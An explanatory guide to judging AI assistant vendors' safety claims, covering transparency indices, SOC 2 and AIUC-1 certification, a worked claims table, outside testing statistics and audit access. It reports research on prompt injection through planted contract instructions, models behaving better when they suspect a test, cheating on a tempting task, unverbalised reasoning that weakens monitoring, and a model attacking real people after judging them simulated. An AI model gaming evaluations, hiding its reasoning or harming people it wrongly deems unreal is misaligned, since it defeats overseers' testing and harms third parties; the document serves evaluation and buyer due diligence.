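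The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers had rewritten the indicators and made several stricter, so that a disclosure had to be useful to earn the point. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

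Part of the fall also reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. Stricter marking alone is unlikely to explain losses that large, because IBM and Writer raised their scores considerably under the same rules.

Companies that release a model's weights (its parameters) tend to disclose more, but not always. The five companies whose flagship models had open weights outscored the eight others in all three groups of indicators, averaging about 50 overall against about 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for that entire lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, which is below the average for companies that kept their weights closed. Anyone can download and test these three companies' models, but a buyer may learn less about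 their training data than about a closed competitor's.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses were also much more open, and the three highest scorers all belong to this group. Their customers may ask more questions. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so with as little harm to their business, because IBM does not compete to build the most capable model and has fewer secrets that rivals want.

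The total score is a poor guide to any particular purchase. Anthropic earned several points that OpenAI didn't and missed only two that OpenAI earned, but one of those two was the indicator for data retention and deletion. For someone with a confidential contract, that indicator may matter more than most of the other 99. The index also measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could earn a point by clearly describing a weak safeguard.

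### Why a document about a model does not cover an agent

An assistant that summarises a contract and emails the summary is an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Vendors publish much less about agents than developers publish about models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026 by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information on each, using public sources and correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents.

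Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published capability scores, often without safety results. Some of these developers probably ran tests they did not publish. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

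A vendor without a card for its agent will often point to the card for the underlying model, but that card isn't enough. Suppose it reports that the model ignored nearly all planted instructions in a test. The vendor then adds its own system prompt, an email tool, memory and permission rules, any of which can change the result. A long system prompt that tells the model to be proactive may make it more likely to act on an instruction planted in a contract, and memory can carry a planted instruction from one task into the next.

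The consequences of a planted instruction also depend on the assistant's tools. A chatbot without tools that follows one may only produce an odd sentence in the summary, while an agent with access to a mailbox may send the contract to a stranger. Permission rules can prevent this, but they are part of the product, not the model. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carried on by itself once a user had started it.

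Often nobody can test the model, the product built on it and the customer's setup together before the customer uses them. The model's developer cannot foresee every product that other companies will build, the vendor may be unable to inspect the model, and the customer decides which folders and accounts to connect. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem in HubSpot's Breeze, a tool that lets businesses build their own agents from templates and runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot requires human approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. The company publishes its compliance certificates and names a firm that did penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but it does not publish the test's methods or results.

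Documents about the underlying model are still worth reading. Almost all of the 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so one good system card can be useful to buyers of many products. Buyers have reason to ask what the vendor has done about any weakness in the card, but the strengths are less informative because the vendor's additions may have undone them.

### What the public learns about failures

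A buyer will also want to know what has gone wrong with a product since its release. The most recent of these surveys is the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI developers. The report uses more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how far 13 organisations document the effects of their models.

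The organisation rated progress on four practices, separately for the leading companies and for the rest of the field. It rated the leaders' progress as significant in sharing information about how people use their models, and as moderate in researching social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field had made only limited progress in reporting incidents. Its progress in sharing usage information is unclear, because the rating is "limited" in one of the summary's tables and "moderate" in another.

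Developers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users. An empty incident page is therefore weak evidence that a product has a clean record, and a buyer should also search news coverage and security researchers' publications. The organisation also notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients, which may help regulators but not a customer filling in a claims table.

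### What SOC 2 reports examine

Vendors that publish little about testing often publish certificates. Staufer and colleagues found compliance standards for all but five of the 30 agents they studied. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable and secure, so a certificate may be the only independent evidence a buyer gets. Its value depends on what the examiner was asked to check.

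The most common document is the SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, meaning procedures such as a quarterly review of which employees can open customers' files. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) explains that the criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, but the vendor chooses which of the other four to include, so a good report can leave out confidentiality.

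The reports come in two types. Suppose a vendor's rule is to remove a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the vendor has designed this control properly and put it in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the control worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The auditor might take a sample of people who left during that period and check when each lost access. Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination* likewise describes one company's Type 2 report as an assessment of both design and operating effectiveness. A Type 1 report is reasonable for a young company with no history to test, but a buyer should expect a Type 2 report from an established vendor.

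The vendor also decides what the auditor examines. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* calls SOC 2 an "assertion-based examination", meaning the vendor's management first makes a written statement about its system and controls, and the auditor then assesses that statement. The buyer should first check whether the report's system description mentions the assistant. The report may also exclude subcontractors' controls, an approach accountants call the carve-out method. If the model's developer is a subcontractor, the report may not cover the servers where the model processes the contract.

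Three other parts of the report deserve attention. The auditor's opinion may be qualified, meaning that the auditor found a significant problem. A Type 2 report lists the tests that failed, called exceptions. The report also lists controls that the vendor expects customers to operate themselves, such as removing their former employees' accounts. If the report's period ended some months ago, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" to cover the gap, but the vendor writes this letter itself and no auditor has checked it.

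None of this establishes whether the assistant will omit clause 14 or follow a planted instruction, because a company with excellent access controls can still run an unreliable model. The AICPA's draft of October 2026 would bring the criteria closer to such questions. Umesh reports that it adds points on AI governance, monitoring of models, manipulation through prompts, poisoned data and the handling of training data. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a companion proposal on how vendors must describe their systems. Until the AICPA adopts these changes, a buyer cannot assume that a SOC 2 report covers any risk specific to AI.

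### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 add

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To be certified, a company must show an external body that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems it finds. Certifiers must follow separate rules, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes as requirements meant to ensure that certification bodies are competent, consistent and reliable. This certification is new. According to Sensiba, a firm that sells these audits, the American accreditation body ANAB accredited its first certifier for the standard in September 2024.

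The certificate applies to the organisation and sets no minimum standard for the assistant. Two companies could follow the same process, assess the same risk of leaking a contract, accept different levels of it, and both keep their certificates. The process is still useful because a vendor that has to assess risks and record its decisions is more likely to notice a problem than one that doesn't check. A buyer should check that the certifier is accredited, read the scope statement to see which activities it covers, and ask for the statement of applicability, where the company lists the controls it uses and justifies those it leaves out.

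AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. It covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and risks to society. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent, and an audit by BSI of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Of the three kinds of document, this is the only one that routinely includes attacks on the agent, so it is the most likely to reveal whether the assistant obeys an instruction in somebody else's contract.

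Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering in October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, writes in *Schellman CEO* that the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers how the vendor handles data and AIUC-1 covers how the agent behaves, and a failure in either could compromise a confidential contract.

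AIUC owns the standard, accredits the auditors and, according to Schellman, also provides insurance for AI agents. Other schemes divide these roles among different bodies. An insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has a good reason to test it thoroughly, but a company that earns money from certificates also has a reason to keep its customers happy. A buyer can't easily tell which incentive is stronger. Customers also help shape the standard. KPMG, the accounting firm, announced in a single press release that it had been certified and would join the consortium behind AIUC-1. Much of the public description of the standard comes from AIUC and from firms with a commercial interest in it.

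A buyer should ask for the test results, including how many attacks succeeded, as well as the certificate. The results apply to the agent as the vendor configured it for the test. If the customer later connects a mailbox or turns off an approval step, the certificate does not cover the changed setup. Even with quarterly tests, the vendor may change the model in the weeks between them.

### A claims table for an invented assistant

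Suppose a company is considering Calder Assistant 3.2, an invented product that summarises documents and sends emails. Calder launched it in September 2026 and licenses the model, Orrin 5, from another invented company, Orrin Labs. In December 2026 the buyer collects the documents and fills in the table for the business plan.

| Exact claim | Evidence | Who tested | Product and version | Date | Exclusions |
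| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Resists 99% of prompt injection attacks" | A figure in the Orrin 5 system card | Orrin Labs | Orrin 5, without Calder's email tool | March 2026 | Human attackers |
| "We never train on your business data" | A clause in the business terms | Nobody outside Calder | Business plan, all versions | Terms of September 2026 | Conversations that users rate |
| "We delete your files after 30 days" | Retention policy, which the business terms incorporate | Nobody outside Calder | All plans | Policy of September 2026 | Flagged files, which Calder keeps for two years; copies at Orrin Labs |
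| "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" | Full report with an unqualified opinion | An accounting firm | Calder's older document storage service | July 2025 to June 2026 | The assistant; Orrin Labs; confidentiality |
| "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | Certificate and scope statement | An accredited certifier | Calder's management of its AI products | May 2026 | Tests of the assistant's behaviour |
| "Red-teamed by independent experts" | One sentence on the security portal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

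Calder's promise not to train on customer conversations is the strongest of its assurances. No outsider has verified it, but it is in the contract, covers the company's plan and gives the company a claim if Calder breaks it. It also has an easily missed exception. An employee who clicks the thumbs-up button after a good summary may release the conversation for training, so the company should tell staff not to rate confidential work.

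The deletion claim covers only Calder's own copies of unflagged files, which Calder promises to delete after 30 days. The buyer doesn't yet know how long Orrin Labs keeps the contract. The ISO/IEC 42001 claim is accurate and gives some reason to think that Calder manages AI risks in an organised way, but it provides no evidence about the quality of a summary or the safety of an email.

The SOC 2 claim is true of Calder but irrelevant to this purchase, because the auditor examined a storage service over a period that ended before the assistant existed. A buyer could easily miss this on a security portal, where the SOC 2 logo probably appears beside the assistant's name. The prompt injection figure has a similar problem, since Orrin Labs tested the model without the tool that makes a successful attack dangerous. The claim about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses,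 comes with no evidence a buyer could check. The buyer therefore can't tell whether the experts did excellent work or spent an afternoon on an early prototype.

The table leaves the buyer with several questions for Calder. How long does Orrin Labs store prompts, and who there can read them? When will a SOC 2 report cover the assistant, and will it include confidentiality? Has anyone tested prompt injection with the email tool connected? Who did the red-teaming, on which version, and what did they find? Someone who can speak for the company should answer in writing, and the important answers belong in the contract. The buyer should keep the completed, dated table as a record of what the person who approved the assistant knew at the time, in case something goes wrong later.

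Calder may have sound security reasons not to publish the details of successful attacks, and a report to a customer under a non-disclosure agreement is a fair compromise. Those reasons don't apply to the name of the testing firm, the date or the version number, which would be of almost no use to an attacker. If Calder refuses to give even those, the buyer should treat the assistant as untested.

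## Testing the assistant from outside

If Calder will not name the experts who tested its assistant, the buyer can run its own test. The buyer needs only black-box access to send the assistant a few hundred contracts and check what it does with them. This tests the whole product, whereas Orrin Labs tested only the model. Such a test finds common faults with little effort, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the assistant has no rare faults. The results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

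### Designing the test

The buyer should define harmful failure before seeing any results, because it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards. The definition should be specific enough to check with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant sent any part of the contract to an address the user did not name. Two careful graders could disagree about a vaguer definition, such as "mishandles confidential information."

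*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint evaluation by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding employees and handling refunds, with 5 to 15 specific criteria for each. One criterion was whether any email disclosed an API key (a password that software uses), which is easier to judge than whether any email disclosed "sensitive information". Nobody attacked the agents, yet none of the three was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

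The researchers scored correctness and safety separately because an agent can leak data while completing a task, or leak nothing only because it failed before writing an email. When an agent did not reach the risky step, they left that criterion out of its safety score. They also counted how often this happened, since an incompetent assistant could otherwise be mistaken for a careful one.

The test tasks should come from real work. People who invent tasks tend to write tidy requests, and wording can matter more than the choice of model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested 17 text models and 6 speech models on whether they disclose that they are AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, and the choice of model only 10–18%. Other behaviours may depend less on wording, but the result is a good reason to copy employees'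 requests as they wrote them, including typing errors. The buyer could draw contracts at random from last year's files and replace the names and figures, since it has not yet decided to trust Calder with the originals.

A random sample will contain few of the cases that could do the most damage. If one contract in 200 contains a planted instruction, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none. The buyer should deliberately add rare and hostile cases, after checking that Calder's terms allow it. Examples include a scan with a missing page, two colleagues with the same surname, a standard clause with one term reversed, and a document containing instructions from the other party to the assistant. The buyer should count these results separately from those for routine contracts, because mixing them would distort both.

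Each trap also needs a matched control, a nearly identical task in which the risky action is the right one. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test Fo, a personal assistant made by their own company, Wajo. In one trap, the user asks to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without approving it. The assistant should ask before sending anything, and the simulated user then refuses permission. In the control, the user agrees and the assistant must send the message. An assistant that refuses everything would pass the traps but fail the controls. Fo passed 91% of the controls, while three models with only basic instructions passed 94% to 95%, so Fo's extra caution made it fail slightly more of them.

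The buyer should run at least some tasks several times, because the same request can produce a good summary on one run and a bad one on the next. Most products add randomness that the buyer usually cannot turn off, and even turning it off may not make the results consistent. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that, in word-choice experiments on several language models, the cloud-hosted models varied from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero.

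Graders should not know which assistant produced a summary or whether the task was a trap. Otherwise, a manager who has spent a month arguing for Calder will find reasons to excuse its mistakes. Testers can mix Calder's summaries with a competitor's and with some that employees wrote, which also shows how often people omit a clause.

Graders should also check what the assistant did, because its own account may be wrong. Baek and colleagues found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they had done, so they examined the contents of the emails. The buyer can do the same by having the assistant send its emails to mailboxes the buyer controls. Software can check the address on every email, and people can judge the summaries. If there are too many summaries for people to read, an AI grader can help, but it can favour its own model's outputs. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore used graders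 from two model families, and used them only for questions that simple software checks could not settle.

The buyer should record the date, the product and version, the subscription plan, the selected mode, the connected accounts and the permissions. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a result differs because the assistant changed or because it was set up differently.

This testing can take a lot of staff time. Olieslagers and colleagues could not compare Fo with its closest commercial rivals, because those assistants run only inside their makers' services and offer no way to run a set of tasks automatically. An employee testing such an assistant has to type in every request.

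### Consistency on easy questions

Repeating a question matters even when a model is almost always right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times.

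The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers, who work at Google, used the six runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on a single try became large on the stricter measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind Astra grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

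Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. If the buyer gives Calder each contract only once, a missing clause could be either kind of error. An employee can catch an occasional omission by running the summary again, but not one that the assistant makes every time.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the exam doesn't measure how often models make elementary mistakes in ordinary work. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and they matter less for a typed contract than for a scanned one. The researchers also tested models without a system prompt or tools, so a finished assistant could do better or worse. Individual human raters made mistakes too. They got 91% of the original questions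 right, although the researchers didn't ask them each question four times.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the researchers had changed, because it solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A contract clause that follows the standard wording except for one reversed term could cause the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the consistency measure at low reasoning effort and 68% at the highest, so a buyer who tests an assistant at high effort learns little about how it performs at the low effort that employees may use.

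### What a clean result rules out

If the buyer tests *n* routine contracts and the assistant sends none to the wrong address, its failure rate could still be above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The buyer can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result very unlikely. By convention this means a probability below 5%, so the highest rate that the test does not rule out is the solution to

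(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. A company that uses the assistant 10,000 times a day could still have 100 failures a day, or none, so a score of 300 out of 300 does not prove that the assistant is safe. The limit is the highest rate that the test leaves open, and the test does not estimate where the true rate lies below it.

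| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures the limit allows at 10,000 uses a day | Staff time at five minutes a trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 a day | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day | 250 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 25,000 hours |

A customer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to establish that an assistant's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and one employee would take more than twelve years to run them by hand. Almost no customer can establish such a low rate by testing alone. The rate a customer needs to establish depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether someone would catch it in time.

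A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Dismissing that failure as a fluke and starting again makes the result meaningless. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 trials without a failure. A vendor that runs ten such batches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and could publish only that one. The buyer should therefore fix the number of trials in advance, count all of them, and ask any vendor that reports a clean result how many other tests it ran.

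### How the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the assistant does not change, and that graders notice every failure. If they notice only four in five, the limit after 300 trials with no observed failures is 1.25%.

In Wajo's test of Fo, the upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure and whether repeat runs are independent. The graders flagged violations in 10 of 172 runs of the trap tasks. Olieslagers and colleagues read the flagged violations and judged that none was a clear harm. They considered some open to dispute and attributed others to grader errors or faults in the test software. These judgements came from Fo's own maker. A reader who accepts them would count zero failures in 172 runs, which gives an upper limit of about 1.7%. But those runs covered only 60 tasks, with up to three runs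 of each. If Fo always handled a given task in the same way, the repeat runs would add no information, and the limit would be 3/60, or 5%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. The researchers base their own statistics on tasks, not runs.

The data from Kelly and colleagues also suggest that repeated runs of one question are far from independent. The five best models got about 3% of answers wrong on a single try. If those errors had been random, only about 60% of question families would have passed all 16 answers, but 86% did because the models kept getting the same few questions wrong. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. A buyer with time for 300 trials therefore gets a more reliable limit on the error rate by testing 300 different contracts than by testing 100 contracts three times each. Repeating a smaller set is still worthwhile because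 it shows how much the assistant varies.

Different models often fail on the same questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three questions caused few errors. An AI grader from another vendor may therefore miss the assistant's mistakes.

Test tasks can stop resembling real ones soon after the test. Employees who start with summaries may later use the assistant to draft replies to suppliers, which the test did not cover. Hostile cases are a more serious problem, because 3/*n* assumes that cases are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses them. If Calder's assistant resists all 300 of the buyer's planted instructions, the 1% limit applies only to instructions like those in the buyer's collection. An attacker looks for a different one and can reuse it once it works.

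The assistant may also change. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to choose questions, and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers finished collecting questions in late July, about four months before the paper appeared, and the three companies released 16 of the 18 tested models after that. At that pace, a company may well replace the version being tested before one employee can finish a six-week test of 3,000 trials. Repeating part of the test can help detect a change, but trials on the old version do not count towards the limit for the new one.

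### Models that suspect a test

The calculation also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Models increasingly recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. An early study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Fortune (October 2025) quoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

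In one of the British government's tests before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is the highest such figure, and it appears in a Chinese news account of UK AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

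Suppose a customer runs 300 trials without seeing a failure, but the model suspects a test in 96% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 12 trials would then be evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from roughly 1% to about 22%. This is close to the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may not behave any differently. Many alignment evaluations also use contrived dilemmas that look very little like a supply contract.

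Evidence is mixed on how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated audits with tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, welcomes these measurements but objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers of the system card don't know whether to expect better or worse behaviour in ordinary use than in the audits.

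A small experiment suggests that a model can look better than it is when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

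OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose, or a false one, shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This may fit with the Fable result, because the added line revealed the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence. For a buyer, keeping the assistant from guessing what the test measures matters more than hiding every sign of a test, so it's better to avoid folder names like "prompt injection cases".

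A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this, *User awareness in frontier models*, with Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, mainly by changing the email address and the notes about the user that the software supplies to the model. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented colleagues of theirs, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

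The average effects were small. Compared with its responses to ordinary users, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known AI people that it would act as it had predicted, was 1.5 points less confident about hard problems, and gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. The researchers were still confident that the effects were real, and some individuals produced much larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. In a narrower comparison across 24 models from several companies, stated confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users for 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

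These results are a bigger concern for a famous auditor than for a company's purchasing department. Much of the research measured the model's confidence in itself, which may have little to do with whether it omits a clause. Even so, the buyer can easily avoid the problem by running the test from ordinary employees' accounts, with their usual job titles and stored memories.

Reading a model's written reasoning is no longer a good way to find out whether it has noticed who the user is. Zhong and colleagues report that an older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning. In the British tests, 凤凰网科技 reports, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that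 would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Most customers also cannot see the full reasoning.

Making the test realistic helps only up to a point. Baek and colleagues disguised internal web addresses and file paths and adjusted dates to fit each story, but still saw agents behave as though they knew they were in a simulation.

A buyer should count a failed test against an assistant even though the vendor may argue that the assistant knew the situation was artificial. During a British government cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets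 were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Sampling from real use

Testers can respond to evaluation awareness by examining what the assistant does in ordinary work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that testers need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports this proposal and an objection from Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

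A customer is well placed to check an assistant's real work, because it already has the records, such as contracts, summaries and sent emails. If a company used its assistant 10,000 times a day and staff checked a random 1% of those uses, they would check 300 in three days. If they found no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 1%. Because the sample would come from real work, nobody would have to assume that test tasks resembled it. The reviewers would need permission to read colleagues' confidential files. They should also draw the sample at random, since employees who choose what to submit will probably leave out the embarrassing cases.

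The company benefits if the model behaves better during real work because it suspects a test. The Mythos 5 incident shows that such a suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because it may take less care with real people if it thinks they are simulated. A sample of real use would include both effects, which a staged test might miss.

Steinhardt objects that sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A reviewer would find the misdirected contract only after a stranger had received it. Checking the sampled emails before they go out would prevent that harm for only one email in a hundred. A sample also contains only what has already occurred. If no supplier has yet planted an instruction in a contract, the records will not show how the assistant responds to one, and if Calder adds a calendar tool next month, there will be no records of its use to sample. Rare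 failures would also take a long time to rule out. At 100 checks a day, it would take more than eight years to put an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

The company therefore still needs staged tests for attacks nobody has tried yet and for features it has not yet turned on. Real use can improve those tests. When a reviewer finds a summary that omits clause 14, the company can add that contract and several close variants to its next test, keeping the employee's wording for the request.

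## Judging an independent audit

A company can't test what happens on the vendor's side, however many contracts it runs through its assistant. Sending prompts won't show whether someone at Orrin Labs opened the supply contract, or whether Orrin's safety staff objected to the model's release. An independent audit, in which a party the vendor doesn't control examines the vendor's claims, can reveal such facts. One audit can also serve thousands of customers who could never inspect the vendor themselves.

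People use the word "audit" loosely, though. It can mean three days of sending prompts to a model, or several years inside a company with the right to open any file. Suppose Calder finally names the people behind its claim "Red-teamed by independent experts" and sends the buyer their report. The buyer should look for the answers to six questions:

1. What did the auditors examine, and in which version?
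2. What access did they have, and for how long?
3. Which criteria did they apply?
4. Who are they, and what else connects them to the vendor?
5. Who paid them?
6. Who could change the report before it came out?

If the report leaves any of these out, the buyer can ask Calder. The answers would help an attacker or a competitor very little, so a refusal is a bad sign.

### What the auditors examined

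An audit can be accurate and still mislead its readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole, and describes several ways this happens. Auditors may examine a company's safest product while the company also runs a riskier one. The vendor may connect a new tool or loosen a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A company may also protect its product well but its internal systems badly, and a thief who steals the model's parameters can run the model without the product's filters.

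Calder adds a system prompt and an email tool to another company's model, so its buyer should pay particular attention to changed settings and to how the parts work together. Brundage and colleagues designed their proposals for developers such as Orrin Labs, not for companies that only build products on a developer's model. They argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The buyer therefore needs evidence about both companies, because a report on Calder alone leaves out the company that processes the contract.

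The criteria matter as much as the scope, because "no significant issues" means little until the reader knows what would have counted as an issue. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims. OpenAI likewise thinks the most useful reports specify which claim a test is meant to support. This approach suits a buyer who already has a table of claims, but the vendor decides what to claim, so auditors who check only claims will miss a risk the vendor never mentions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the claims and also measure the company against outside standards, using tests the auditors choose.

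### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which shows auditors only a system's inputs and outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit, for five reasons. Such auditors struggle to build a general understanding of the system and have to rely on rules of thumb to guess which unusual inputs might cause trouble. They can't study components separately. Their results can mislead, since a system may pass statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is flawed. Methods for explaining a system's decisions from the outside are often unreliable. Finally, black-box results give engineers little help in fixing a failure.

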